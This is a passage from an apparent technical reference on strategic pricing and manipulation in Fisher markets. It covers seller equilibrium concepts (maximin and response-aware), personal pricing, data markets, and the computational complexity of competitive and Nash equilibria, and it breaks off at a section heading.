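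### An equilibrium for cautious sellers

Even the revenue-maximising allocations can divide the money between sellers in different ways, so a seller who considers a new price may not know what it would bring in. Li and Tang assume that sellers expect the worst. Let $R_k(p)$ be the lowest revenue that seller $k$ gets in any revenue-maximising stable allocation at prices $p$. Prices $p$ and a revenue-maximising stable allocation $x$ form a maximin equilibrium if

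$$R_k(p') \ \le\ \sum_{j \in J_k} p_j \sum_i x_{ij}$$

for every seller $k$ and all prices $p'$ that differ from $p$ only on the set $J_k$ of goods that seller $k$ owns. In other words, no seller can guarantee a higher revenue by changing only their own prices. Li and Tang also prove that if a buyer has money left over, some seller can increase their own worst-case revenue by raising a price. This doesn't quite rule out an equilibrium with unspent money, because that seller may already be earning more than their worst case.

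Li and Tang prove that every competitive equilibrium is a maximin equilibrium if all buyers face the same prices and have the same priority:

1. Start from the competitive allocation and let seller $k$ change some prices. Take the goods whose prices rose away from their buyers, and leave everything else where it is.
2. The buyers still hold only goods that were among their best deals, at the old prices or lower ones. The goods they have lost are now worse deals. Each buyer is therefore getting the best value for the money they are still spending.
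3. From such a starting point, there is always a revenue-maximising stable allocation that sells at least as much of every good. In that allocation, all the other sellers still sell out at their old prices.
4. The competitive revenues add up to all the money in the market. Since the other sellers earn as much as before, seller $k$ can't earn more.

A market can have other maximin equilibria. In Li and Tang's example, seller 1 owns good 1 and seller 2 owns goods 2 and 3. Two buyers have 2 units of money each. Buyer 1's weights on the three goods are (2, 1, 0) and buyer 2's are (1/3, 1, 1). The table compares the competitive prices with two other equilibria. The utilities were calculated for this reference.

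| Prices | Buyer 1 gets | Buyer 2 gets | Sellers' revenues | Buyers' utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1), competitive | good 1 | goods 2 and 3 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| (4/3, 2/3, 2) | goods 1 and 2 | good 3 | 1.33 and 2.67 | 3 and 1 |
| (4/3, 2/3, 3) | goods 1 and 2 | two thirds of good 3 | 1.33 and 2.67 | 3 and 0.67 |

At prices (4/3, 2/3, 2), good 2 is the best deal for buyer 2 too, but buyer 1 has bought it all, so buyer 2 has to pay 2 for good 3. If seller 1 charged more, buyer 1 would buy good 2 first and have at most 4/3 left for good 1. If seller 1 charged less, they would earn less for the same unit. Seller 2 can't be sure of more than 8/3 either, because the buyers have only 4 units of money in total, and at any prices for goods 2 and 3 there is a revenue-maximising allocation in which seller 1 sells out and earns 4/3.

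Every good sells out at these prices. If seller 2 instead charges 3 for good 3, as in the last row, a third of it stays unsold. Buyer 2 values good 1 so little that good 3 is still the better deal, so seller 2's revenue doesn't change and only buyer 2 is worse off.

It now matters who owns which goods, although ownership doesn't affect the competitive equilibrium. If seller 1 also owned good 3, seller 2 could raise the price of good 2 from 2/3 to 1 and still be sure of selling it, because buyer 2 would prefer good 2 at that price to good 3 at a price of 2. Seller 2 gains nothing from this while it owns both goods, because buyer 2 would otherwise spend the same money on good 3.

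The sellers in Li and Tang's model can be extremely cautious. In an example constructed for this reference, three sellers have one good each and three buyers have 1 unit of money each. Buyer 1 wants only good 1. Buyer 2 values good 2 at 1 and good 1 at 0.5. Buyer 3 values goods 2 and 3 at 1 each. The competitive prices are (1, 1, 1). If seller 1 raises the price of good 1 to 2, buyer 1 still spends everything on it, so seller 1's revenue can't fall. If buyer 3 also happens to choose good 2 over good 3, buyer 2 finds good 2 sold out and spends 1 unit of money on good 1, which doubles seller 1's revenue. A sensible seller would try this, but the competitive prices still count as a maximin equilibrium because the gain isn't guaranteed. Li and Tang acknowledge that real sellers might take such chances.

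### Serving some buyers first

Even cautious sellers can sometimes gain by deviating from the competitive equilibrium if they may choose whom to serve first. In the example with three goods, the competitive prices are (2, 1, 1). If seller 2 instead charges 2/3 for good 2 and 2 for good 3, and serves buyer 1 first, buyer 1 buys all of good 2 and spends the remaining 4/3 on good 1. Buyer 2 also wants good 2, but none is left, so they spend their 2 units of money on good 3. Seller 2's revenue rises from 2 to 8/3, and a third of good 1 stays unsold.

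Both buyers pay the same prices here, and seller 2's gain depends on the priority. Without it, buyer 2 might get good 2 and have only 4/3 left for good 3, so seller 2's guaranteed revenue would be only 2 (calculation made for this reference). Seller 2 gains by offering the bargain to buyer 1, who would otherwise spend the money with seller 1. Buyer 2 has no attractive alternative and pays seller 2 anyway.

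Li and Tang give ride-hailing as a practical example. The fare may depend only on the car and the route, but the platform decides which passenger gets which driver, so it can favour some passengers without charging anyone a different price.

### Personal prices

Sellers have more ways to manipulate the market if they can charge each buyer a different price. In the running market, suppose seller 2 charges everyone the competitive price of 10. Seller 1 can charge buyer 1 a price of 30 for good 1. Buyer 1 still prefers this to good 2 and spends all 10 units of money on a third of good 1. Seller 1 offers the other two thirds to buyer 2 at a price of 2.90, just low enough that buyer 2 prefers it to good 2. Seller 1 earns 11.93 instead of 10, and seller 2 earns 8.07 (calculations made for this reference). Seller 1 could not have gained by charging every buyer the same price.

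Li and Tang prove that personal prices can leave a market without any equilibrium. Their market has the same structure as the running one, with 2 units of money per buyer. With the buyers numbered as in the running market, the weights are (2, 1) for buyer 1 and (1, 2) for buyer 2. Let seller 2 charge buyer 1 a price of $a$ for good 2 and buyer 2 a price of $b$. Seller 1 can then always secure more than 2:

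- If $a > 1$, seller 1 charges buyer 1 more than 2 for good 1, which is still the better deal for them, and sells the rest cheaply to buyer 2, as above.
- If $a \le 1$ and $b < 2$, seller 2 can't earn as much as 2 from one unit of good 2. Seller 1 charges both buyers 4 and collects all the money they have left.
- If $a \le 1$ and $b > 2$, buyer 2 is willing to pay more than 1 for good 1, so seller 1 sells nearly all of it to them. Buyer 1 can spend at most 1 on good 2 and has to spend the rest on the sliver of good 1 that seller 1 offers at an enormous price.
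- If $a \le 1$ and $b = 2$, seller 1 charges buyer 2 almost nothing and buyer 1 an enormous price. Buyer 2 spends a little on good 1, so seller 2 sells part of good 2 to buyer 1 for a lower price and earns less than 2. The rest of the money goes to seller 1.

By symmetry, seller 2 can also earn more than 2 whatever seller 1 charges. The buyers have only 4 units of money in total, so at any prices at least one seller earns 2 or less and could earn more by changing what it charges.

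This proof assumes the other seller's prices stay fixed. In the last case, seller 2 could respond to the enormous price by charging buyer 1 more for good 2 without losing them as a customer. Li and Tang therefore also study two sellers who match each other's prices. Each seller names a price per unit of utility for each buyer. The buyer goes first to the seller who named the lower price, but both sellers then charge the higher one. This approximates a rival who always follows a price rise and stays just below it.

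Whether the competitive outcome is still an equilibrium now depends on how similar the sellers' holdings are. Li and Tang keep the same two buyers and two goods but let both sellers own parts of each good. The competitive prices are a Nash equilibrium exactly when each seller owns between a third and two thirds of each good. If each seller owns one whole good, there is an equilibrium in which both name a price of 4/3 for the buyer who prefers their good and 1 for the other buyer, compared with a competitive price of 1 per unit of utility. Each buyer then gets half of each good, and their utility falls from 2 to 1.5. The sellers still earn 2 each, but a seller who stopped charging personal prices would lose revenue to the other. Sellers in the running example reached the same even split when they competed for auto-bidding buyers by choosing whom to serve.

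### Goods that sellers can copy

A seller of data can sell the same dataset to every buyer, so supply never limits sales and prices don't need to balance supply and demand. Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets*, study sellers who each post a price per record to buyers with fixed budgets. They measure the value of data by how much it improves a buyer's predictions. If the quantity the buyer wants to predict and the errors in the records are normally distributed, each record adds a fixed amount to the precision of the prediction (one divided by its variance), so utilities are linear. Each buyer can use at most one copy of each dataset.

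The following market is a version of theirs, with figures calculated for this reference. Ten small buyers have 1 unit of money each and value dataset 1 ten times as much as dataset 2. A large buyer has 10 units and wants only dataset 1. When both datasets offer equal value for money, the small buyers choose dataset 1. This happens at prices of 10 for dataset 1 and 1 for dataset 2, so seller 1 earns 20 and seller 2 earns nothing. Seller 2 then cuts the price to 0.99, attracts the small buyers and earns 9.90. Seller 1 cuts the price to 9.90 and gets them back. The price cuts continue until seller 2 charges slightly less than 0.50. Seller 1 then earns more by returning to a price of 10, because the large buyer pays it in full and the small buyers still have about half their money to spend on dataset 1 after buying dataset 2. Seller 2 responds by raising the price to just under 1, and the undercutting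 starts again.

Chaudhury and colleagues choose the numbers so that, at any pair of prices, at least one seller can raise their revenue by more than 36%, which rules out even rough stability. They then let sellers charge more per record as a buyer takes more records, for example by splitting a dataset into parts with different prices. A Nash equilibrium may still not exist, but there are always prices at which no seller can more than double their revenue by switching to a single price per record. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's announcement of the work, *When data doesn’t play by the rules* (2026), overstates this result by describing it as a guaranteed stable equilibrium. A seller might still gain a great deal from such a switch, and perhaps more from a more elaborate price schedule. In simulations with news data and stock prices, however, the sellers always settled on an exact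 Nash equilibrium.

Chaudhury and colleagues note that, for ordinary goods and linear utilities, competitive prices are also a Nash equilibrium between sellers who post prices. This depends on how buyers break ties. In the earlier market with three sellers, for example, the competitive prices are an equilibrium only if buyer 3 chooses the good that nobody else wants.

### A price rise that a rival can undo

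In *RARE* (October 2026), Bhaskar Ray Chaudhury, Jugal Garg, Xin Huang and Eklavya Sharma proposed an equilibrium concept for markets like these. Their main example has two datasets and two buyers with 1 unit of money each. Buyer 1 has weights (1.5, 1) and buyer 2 has (1, 1.5). The table shows the outcomes at different prices (the utilities and the last row were calculated for this reference).

| Prices | Seller 1 earns | Seller 2 earns | Buyer 1's utility | Buyer 2's utility |
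|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50) | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (0.74, 0.50) | 1.24 | 0.76 | 2.02 | 2.18 |
| (0.74, 0.74) | 1 | 1 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| (0.74, 1) | 0.74 | 1.26 | 1.76 | 1.5 |

When each dataset costs 0.50, both buyers buy both. If seller 1 raises the price to 0.74, dataset 1 is still the better deal for buyer 1, who buys it in full and has 0.26 left for dataset 2. Buyer 2 buys dataset 2 first and spends the remaining 0.50 on part of dataset 1. Seller 1's revenue rises from 1 to 1.24, and seller 2's falls from 1 to 0.76. If seller 2 then charges 0.74 too, both sellers earn 1 again.

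Higher prices aren't a Nash equilibrium either. At prices (1, 1), each buyer spends their whole budget on their favourite dataset, and each seller earns 1. But if seller 1 cuts the price to just below 2/3, both buyers buy dataset 1 in full, and seller 1 earns almost 4/3.

The failure is typical. If there are two datasets and all buyers have 1 unit of money and weights between 1 and 2, a Nash equilibrium exists only if every buyer has the same ratio between the two weights. The proof rules out all other cases:

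1. If the prices add up to less than 1, buyers have money left over, and either seller can charge more and still sell a full copy to everyone.
2. If the prices add up to exactly 1, everybody buys both datasets. Since the buyers' ratios differ, at least one buyer finds one dataset the better deal, and its seller can raise the price slightly. That buyer pays the higher price. The others pay this seller at least as much as before, because the rival can't take more than its own price from anyone.
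3. If the prices add up to more than 1, a seller can win over any indifferent buyer with a tiny cut. A seller who charges less than 1 and has a loyal buyer can raise the price a little. Only prices of at least 1 remain.
4. At such prices, each buyer spends everything on one dataset. The seller with at most half of the revenue can cut the price to just over 0.50 and sell a full copy to everyone, because nobody values one dataset twice as much as the other.

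If all buyers value dataset 1 at 1.5 times dataset 2, prices (0.60, 0.40) are an equilibrium. A seller who charged more would become every buyer's second choice and receive only the money buyers had left after buying from the rival, which equals the seller's old revenue.

Copying matters because each buyer wants only one copy of a dataset. A buyer who has bought a full copy of their favourite spends the rest of their money elsewhere, so a seller who raises the favourite's price takes money from the rival. When goods are in limited supply and utilities are linear, there is no cap on how much of a good a buyer wants. At competitive prices, buyers already spend all their money on their best deals, so a seller who raises a price earns the same or less.

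Limited goods have the same problem if a buyer's utility from more of a good drops sharply after a certain amount. Chaudhury, Garg, Huang and Sharma split the supply of each good into as many shares as there are buyers, and assume that a buyer who already has one share of a good gets almost no extra utility from more of it. Buyers then behave as if each share were a copy, and prices are a Nash equilibrium in this market exactly when the prices per share are a Nash equilibrium in the market for copies. In the example, each buyer wants half a unit of each good, so the prices per unit double. Seller 1 can gain by raising a price from 1 to 1.48, and no Nash equilibrium exists. The buyers' utilities here are piecewise linear, like those that allowed the unlimited gains from misreporting described earlier.

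### Equilibrium when rivals respond

In a Response-Aware Rational Equilibrium, or response-aware equilibrium for short, sellers take their rivals' reactions into account. Let $R_j(p)$ be seller $j$'s revenue at prices $p$. Suppose seller $j$ changes their price to $q_j$ and the other sellers respond, which leads to the prices $q$. The response is individually rational if none of the others earns less than immediately after seller $j$'s change:

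$$R_k(q) \ \ge\ R_k(q_j, p_{-j}) \quad \text{for every } k \neq j,$$

where $p_{-j}$ stands for the other sellers' old prices. The prices $p$ are a response-aware equilibrium if, for every seller $j$ and every price $q_j$, such a response exists with $R_j(q) \le R_j(p)$. Every Nash equilibrium qualifies, because leaving prices alone is always individually rational.

The condition applies to each responder separately. If it applied only to their total revenue, some sellers might have to give up revenue so that others could earn more. In an example with three datasets, sellers 1 and 3 respond to a price cut by seller 2. Their combined revenue rises from 1 to 1.6, but seller 1's falls from 1 to 0.62. Seller 1 has no reason to take part unless seller 3 pays them.

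The existence theorem assumes that every buyer always wants more of every good. It also assumes that the allocation rule is continuous, so that small price changes never make the allocation jump, and Pareto efficient for the buyers, given the prices and their budgets. Under these assumptions, a response-aware equilibrium exists for goods in limited supply, with any number of buyers and sellers and any budgets. For goods that sellers can copy, it exists if all budgets are equal. If budgets differ, there are prices at which responses can limit a seller's gain to a factor of the average budget divided by the smallest one, which is 2 for budgets of 1, 1 and 4.

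The proof is easiest to follow for copies and buyers with 1 unit of money each:

1. Look only at prices that add up to 1. Every buyer can then afford everything, and a seller who charges less just earns less, so rivals need to deter only price rises.
2. After a price rise, buyers still spend all their money, so the seller's gain equals the others' loss. A response that gives every seller their old revenue back is individually rational and removes the gain.
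3. At any such prices, the rivals can undo every price rise by at least one seller. Suppose instead that each seller had a rise that rivals couldn't undo. Raise all prices towards these levels in varying proportions. The Knaster–Kuratowski–Mazurkiewicz lemma, a result from topology, guarantees a combination at which one seller has reached their level and everyone earns their old revenue. The other sellers' prices in this combination undo that seller's rise, which is a contradiction.
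4. Apply the same lemma to all the prices that add up to 1. It yields prices at which rivals can undo a rise by any seller.

Extremely large price rises need a separate argument, because rivals may not be able to restore everyone's old revenue, although they can still make such a rise unprofitable.

Linear utilities violate the continuity assumption because a tiny price change can make a buyer move all their money to another good. The theorem still holds for them in a weaker form, in which the allocation can be chosen separately for each price change and response.

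In the equilibrium that the proof constructs, sellers collect the buyers' entire budgets if the goods are in limited supply, or if the goods can be copied and their buyers have equal budgets. For goods in limited supply, sellers also collect the entire budgets at competitive prices, since their total revenue is always the smaller of the buyers' money and the sum of the prices. The result is more significant for goods that can be copied, such as data, because a low price would leave buyers with unspent money.

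### Too many equilibria

There are many response-aware equilibria. In the example with two datasets, any pair of equal prices $(t, t)$ with $t \ge 0.50$ is one. If one seller gains by changing their price, the other earns less than 1 and can get back to 1 by matching the new price.

By the same argument, any equal prices of 10 or more count as an equilibrium in the running market, even prices of a million, at which the buyers get almost nothing. At prices (100, 100), for example, each buyer gets a tenth of their favourite good and a utility of 1 instead of 10. Seller 1 could cut the price to 29, attract both buyers and double their revenue to 20, but seller 2 could match the cut, and both would earn 10 again. Under Li and Tang's concept, prices above 33.33 are not equilibria, because a seller can guarantee a gain by undercutting (calculations made for this reference).

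Deterrence also requires only that rivals have a suitable response, even if they would not choose it. When seller 1 charges 0.74 for dataset 1, seller 2 does better by charging 1, which brings in 1.26 (last row of the table), than by matching. Seller 1 would then want to cut its price to just below 2/3, and the price changes would continue (calculations made for this reference). A seller who expects rivals to respond slowly may also change its price for the temporary gain.

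Economists have long worried about price matching, since sellers who expect rivals to follow every price change have little reason to compete. Retailers such as Best Buy promise to match competitors' lower prices, which sounds good for customers. In the example, seller 2 matches a price rise, and both buyers lose about a quarter of their utility while the sellers earn no more than at the start. Chaudhury, Garg, Huang and Sharma reply that the equilibria they construct differ from collusion. Colluding sellers forgo immediately profitable price cuts because they fear a price war. At these equilibrium prices, every good sells in full, so no seller would profit from a cut even if rivals kept their prices unchanged.

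This defence covers only the equilibria that the proof constructs. At (1, 1) in the example with datasets, a seller could earn a third more by undercutting and is deterred only by the expected response, as in tacit collusion. The definition doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of equilibrium, so anyone who uses it to predict prices needs another reason to expect the lower prices. The researchers consider the question relevant to AI pricing agents because, in experiments with language models, anticipating rivals' reactions can influence the agents' prices.

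## How hard strategic outcomes are to compute

A seller has to compute response-aware prices before charging them, an organiser has to compute competitive prices, and a buyer has to find a profitable lie. Computer scientists call a problem easy if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Li and Tang argue that if nobody can compute an equilibrium efficiently, the owner of a market can hardly implement it, and traders who learn from experience are unlikely to reach it.

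### The competitive benchmark

Several algorithms find the exact competitive equilibrium in polynomial time when utilities are linear. The Eisenberg-Gale program also covers the other CES utilities, but their equilibrium prices can be irrational, in which case an algorithm can't give them exactly but can approximate them to any precision. The organiser of a reporting game can therefore compute the equilibrium, at least approximately, for any CES utilities the buyers report, whether or not the reports are true.

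This changes if a buyer can value further units of a good less after a certain amount, as in the market that allowed unlimited gains from misreporting. Such utilities are separable, piecewise-linear and concave, meaning that each good contributes its own amount to the total and its value per unit falls in steps. The Eisenberg-Gale program still has a solution, but its multipliers no longer work as prices. At those prices, a buyer would pay for the whole bundle at the value of the last unit, which is lower than the average, and so might have money left over (derived for this reference).

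Chen and Teng, and independently Vazirani and Yannakakis, proved that finding a competitive equilibrium for these utilities is PPAD-complete, meaning that it belongs to PPAD and is PPAD-hard. PPAD consists of search problems that always have a solution, for the same reason that a path through a network that starts somewhere must also end somewhere, even if the network is too large to walk through. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in PPAD, and most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists. According to Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, the best-known example of a PPAD-hard problem is finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game in which players may randomise.

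These proofs covered only approximations whose error shrinks as the market grows, so an algorithm that came within 1% might still have existed. Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2026), in *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets*, ruled this out unless every problem in PPAD is easy. In their $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium, every buyer still gets the best affordable bundle, but demand may miss supply by up to $\varepsilon$ for each good:

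$$\Big|\sum_i x_{ij} - 1\Big| \le \varepsilon.$$

Finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for every constant $\varepsilon$ below 1/11, so even prices at which demand is between 91% and 109% of supply are hard to find. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) raised the threshold to 1/9, even when all buyers have the same budget and each buyer's utility from a good rises linearly up to a cap.

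The proof for 1/11 builds a market that imitates a logic circuit. Each variable in the circuit becomes a good, with a high price standing for 1 and a price near zero for 0. Buyers whose demand for each good is capped link the goods. In an illustration constructed for this reference, a buyer has 0.4 units of money and wants 0.4 of a unit of good 1 before spending anything on good 2. This buyer has nothing left for good 2 if good 1 costs 1, but spends nearly all the money on good 2 if good 1 is almost free. A high price for good 1 therefore tends to keep the price of good 2 low, which is how a NOT gate behaves. Prices that roughly clear the market then give consistent values for the entire circuit, and finding such values is PPAD-hard.

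We could instead require the market to clear exactly but let buyers accept a bundle worth at least $1-\delta$ times the best one they can afford. This is easy for $\delta = 1/2$, because Garg and colleagues proved in 2026 that any allocation with the highest Nash social welfare has prices that meet these conditions. Deligkas and colleagues prove that the problem is PPAD-hard for some small constant $\delta$ if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is true. The conjecture states that it is PPAD-hard to find values that approximately satisfy all but a small fraction of the gates in a circuit. Conversely, they prove that a hardness proof for a broad class of markets that includes theirs would establish the conjecture.

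All these hardness results apply only when the number of buyers and the number of goods both grow. If either number is fixed, an algorithm by Devanur and Kannan finds an exact equilibrium in polynomial time.

### Equilibria of the reporting game

Finding one Nash equilibrium can be much easier than finding all of them, or the worst one. In the linear reporting game, one equilibrium takes no more work to find than the competitive prices, because it is an equilibrium for every buyer to report those prices as weights, as Adsul and colleagues propose. For Leontief buyers, Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta prove that uniform reports are always an equilibrium, so finding one requires no computation.

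For two linear buyers, Adsul and colleagues describe every equilibrium. Both buyers always submit the same report, so we need only find the possible price vectors. With $B$ as the total money, the method goes as follows:

1. Sort the goods by $u_{1j}/u_{2j}$, from highest to lowest.
2. For each good $k$, suppose that buyer 1 gets every good before $k$ on the list, buyer 2 gets every good after it, and they share good $k$. This requires $\sum_j p_j = B$, $\sum_{j<k} p_j < B_1$ and $\sum_{j>k} p_j < B_2$.
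3. Each buyer must also truly prefer their own goods at these prices. For all $i \le k \le j$, this means $u_{1j}\,p_i \le u_{1i}\,p_j$ and $u_{2i}\,p_j \le u_{2j}\,p_i$.
4. Repeat this for the cases in which the buyers share no good and buyer 1's goods cost exactly $B_1$.

Every condition is linear in the prices, so each case gives a convex set of prices, which may be empty. There are $m$ cases with a shared good and $m-1$ without one. In the running market, the buyers share good 2 if its price is between 10 and 15.38, share good 1 if its price is in that range, and share nothing at prices (10, 10). Linear programming can then find, for example, the highest price a particular seller could get in any equilibrium (calculations made for this reference).

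The worst equilibrium for two buyers is even easier to find. The equilibrium payoffs lie on a concave curve, so both the sum of utilities and the Nash social welfare are lowest at one of its ends. We therefore only need to compare two outcomes, one in which both buyers report buyer 1's true weights and one in which both report buyer 2's (derived for this reference).

With three or more buyers, no full description of the equilibria is known. Adsul and colleagues' three necessary conditions can rule out a set of reports as an equilibrium but cannot confirm that it is one. Nobody seems to have published an algorithm for finding all the equilibria or the worst one, or a proof that no efficient algorithm exists.

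### Equilibria of the trading post

In a trading post with two linear buyers who want every good, both must bid on every good in equilibrium, since a sole bidder would always want to bid less. An extra unit of money must bring buyer 1 the same utility $\lambda_1$ on every good, and buyer 2 the same utility $\lambda_2$. These conditions are $u_{1j}\,x_{2j}/p_j = \lambda_1$ and $u_{2j}\,x_{1j}/p_j = \lambda_2$. Dividing one by the other removes the price. With $\theta = \lambda_1/\lambda_2$, this gives

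$$x_{1j} = \frac{u_{1j}}{u_{1j} + \theta\, u_{2j}}, \qquad p_j \ \text{proportional to}\ \frac{u_{1j}\,u_{2j}}{u_{1j} + \theta\, u_{2j}}.$$

The prices add up to $B$, so $\theta$ alone determines the whole outcome. The only remaining condition is that buyer 1 spends $B_1$, which becomes a polynomial equation in $\theta$ of degree at most $2m-1$. The market therefore has at most $2m-1$ equilibria, and ordinary root-finding locates them all. With weights (10, 1) and (1, 10) and equal budgets, the root 1 gives the symmetric equilibrium, and the roots 0.17 and 5.9 give the two lopsided ones described earlier (derived for this reference).

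Liu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game*, study the same two-buyer game under the name Colonel Blotto, with goods as battlefields and bids as troops. They credit Kim and colleagues (2018) with a method for identifying all its equilibria, and note that nobody has found a closed formula for these equilibria.

With $n$ buyers, the same steps leave $n$ unknown values $\lambda_i$ and $n$ budget equations. For any fixed $n$, general algorithms for polynomial equations still solve this system in polynomial time, so the problem can be hard only when the number of buyers grows (derived for this reference). No published algorithm or hardness proof seems to cover that case.

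The closest results are for Colonel Blotto games, where players divide whole units of a budget over several battlefields, which they may value differently, and the highest bidder wins each one. *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* (Pollatos and Kontogiannis, 2026) shows that if tied bidders split a battlefield's value, finding a good approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard with only five players. If every tied bidder gets the full value, an exact equilibrium without randomising can be found in polynomial time. Since changing the rule for ties can make the problem easy or hard, we can't assume that either result holds under a rule that divides every good in proportion to the bids.

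*The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) covers the proportional rule, but only for one prize and without budgets. The model raises each contestant's effort to a power. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete when many contestants have powers between 1 and 2, and easy when few do. (Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers expect that none exists.) The trading post's rule corresponds to a power of exactly 1 for everyone, which is an easy case.

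### Best responses

Computing how one buyer should respond to the others is a much simpler problem, and in several cases it takes little more than sorting a list.

A Leontief buyer who faces a single rival can use a closed formula. The prices add up to at most $B$, so the rival can always afford an amount $B_2/B$ of the good they report needing most, along with the matching amounts of the others. Buyer 1 can have at most what remains,

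$$r_j = 1 - \frac{B_2}{B}\cdot\frac{u_{2j}}{\max_k u_{2k}},$$

and gets exactly that by reporting needs in the proportions $r_j$. The resulting utility is $\min_j r_j/u_{1j}$. With equal budgets and needs of (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), the remainder is (3/4, 1/2) and the utility is 9/8, as before (formula derived for this reference). With several rivals who need different goods most, no single set of prices hurts them all equally, and the formula no longer applies.

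A linear buyer whose rivals all submit the same report $p$ can't get better terms than the prices $p$, as we saw earlier. The buyer therefore does best by buying goods at those prices in order of true value for money, taking each one in full until the budget runs out. Reporting $p$, changed slightly to avoid ties, achieves this. If the rivals' reports differ but there are two goods, the buyer only has to choose the price ratio. The payoff is a concave function of the price of good 1 between consecutive ratios at which some rival switches goods, so the buyer can find the best ratio by maximizing the payoff on each interval and comparing the results (derived for this reference).

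In the trading post, a linear buyer can find the best bids with the formula of Feldman and colleagues in about $m \log m$ steps, mostly to sort the goods. Liu and colleagues compare the process to pouring water into connected vessels. Suppose buyer 2 bids 2.31 and 7.69 in the running market. Buyer 1's first unit of money is worth far more on good 1 than on good 2, so buyer 1 puts the first 5.38 units there. After that, extra money is equally valuable on both goods, and buyer 1 splits the remaining 4.62 evenly. This gives the equilibrium bids of 7.69 and 2.31 (calculations made for this reference).

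If a computing job can run on at most $k$ machines, Feldman and colleagues no longer have an efficient way to find the best bids. They instead swap one machine at a time until no swap helps. They suspect that this finds the optimum but have not proved it.

Liu and colleagues also solve a harder problem, in which one buyer commits to bids first and the rival sees them before responding. The rival could drop any combination of goods, so a naive search would have to check up to $2^m - 1$ cases. They prove that, against the best commitment, the rival bids only on the first $k$ goods, for some $k$, in a list sorted by the ratio of the two buyers' values. Only $m$ cases need checking, so the best commitment can be computed in polynomial time. In the running market, buyer 1's best commitment is 6.66 on good 1 and 3.34 on good 2, which raises buyer 1's payoff from 8.38 to 8.52 and lowers buyer 2's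 to 7.75 (calculations made for this reference). In extreme markets, the first mover's gain can be arbitrarily large.

A buyer who divides a budget among sellers with several items each can find a nearly optimal split if they know everyone's values and budgets, so the main obstacle is getting that information. The payoff can have several peaks, as we saw with *Proportional Dynamics in Linear Fisher Markets with Auto-bidding*, but this doesn't prove that the split is hard to compute. What the buyer gets from one seller depends only on the money given to that seller, so the buyer can tabulate the payoff from each seller for a grid of amounts and combine the tables one seller at a time. Spending more with a seller never lowers the payoff from that seller and never raises the payoff per unit of money, so a fine grid loses little. With ten sellers, about 1,000 amounts per seller are enough to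 come within 1% of the optimum, which means solving about 10,000 small linear markets (derived for this reference).

The sellers' problem in this model is convex, so standard methods solve it.

### Sellers who post prices

When sellers post prices, even working out who buys what takes an algorithm. Li and Tang's algorithm finds a stable allocation, in which no buyer has a justified complaint, in strongly polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps depends on the number of buyers and goods but not on the size of the budgets. With divisible goods, the procedure of applications and rejections described earlier can loop. Suppose buyer 1 loses a little of good 1 and spends the money on good 2, where they have priority over buyer 2. Buyer 2 then moves the same sum to good 1, where they have priority over buyer 1, who loses more of it. A tiny sum can circulate like this for a very long time,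 and with personal prices it can shrink on each cycle without ever reaching zero (illustration constructed for this reference). Li and Tang's algorithm detects such loops and resolves each one in a single step.

A market can have many stable allocations. If all buyers face the same prices and have the same priority, Li and Tang find the one with the highest total revenue in strongly polynomial time by treating money as a flow through a network. Finding the one with the lowest revenue is APX-hard, which means that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get arbitrarily close to the lowest revenue.

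This asymmetry also appears when we pair people off. The largest possible number of pairs is easy to find, but the smallest number that leaves no further pair possible is hard to find, because it takes an unlucky combination of choices. In the earlier market with two goods at a price of 1, one buyer's unlucky choice halved total revenue. Li and Tang prove that the revenues of two stable allocations never differ by more than this factor of 2, so any stable allocation gives a rough estimate of both the highest and lowest revenue.

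If sellers may rank buyers as they like, finding the highest revenue is also APX-hard, even when all buyers pay the same prices. Personal prices don't remove this difficulty in general. The exception is a market without ties where each seller gives priority to the buyers who pay most, because it has only one stable allocation.

Finding an equilibrium between the sellers is easy if all buyers are treated equally, because the competitive prices are one of Li and Tang's maximin equilibria. A single seller's best response can still be hard to compute. Chaudhury and colleagues prove that when a seller splits a dataset into parts with different prices, finding the best prices is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem), even when all other prices are known and fixed. Money a buyer spends on one part is no longer available for the others, so the seller can't set the prices one at a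 time.

*RARE* describes a process that leads sellers to a response-aware equilibrium. In this equilibrium, whenever a seller could profit by changing its price, its rivals can deter the change with a response that doesn't lose them revenue. Let $V_j$ be the highest revenue that seller $j$ can guarantee by changing its price if the rivals choose, among the responses that don't lose them revenue, the one that hurts seller $j$ most. Up to an arbitrarily small error, prices are a response-aware equilibrium exactly when every seller $j$ already earns at least $V_j$.

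Suppose sellers can copy their goods, the $n$ buyers have equal budgets, and all prices start at zero. In each round, some of the sellers who charge less than $V_j/n$ raise their price to that level. Every buyer still buys every good, so a seller who raises the price earns $V_j$ and the others earn the same as before. If the seller with the most to gain always moves, total revenue rises by more than $\delta$ in each round where that seller could gain more than $\delta$, but it can never exceed the buyers' money $B$. So if small price changes never make the buyers' purchases jump, the sellers need at most $B/\delta$ rounds to reach prices at which nobody can guarantee more than $\delta$ extra. For $B = 2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that is at most 200 rounds.

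The hard part is computing $V_j$. In the earlier example with two datasets, starting from prices of zero, seller 1 can guarantee 6/7 by charging 6/7. Seller 2 hurts seller 1 most by charging either 1 or just under 4/7, and seller 1 earns 6/7 in both cases (calculated for this reference). With more sellers, each one has to search over every combination of prices its rivals might choose. Chaudhury, Garg, Huang and Sharma leave open how efficiently anyone can compute $V_j$ or find a response-aware equilibrium directly. For linear utilities and goods in limited supply, the competitive prices provide a shortcut if buyers break ties in the right way.

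### Does difficulty deter manipulation?

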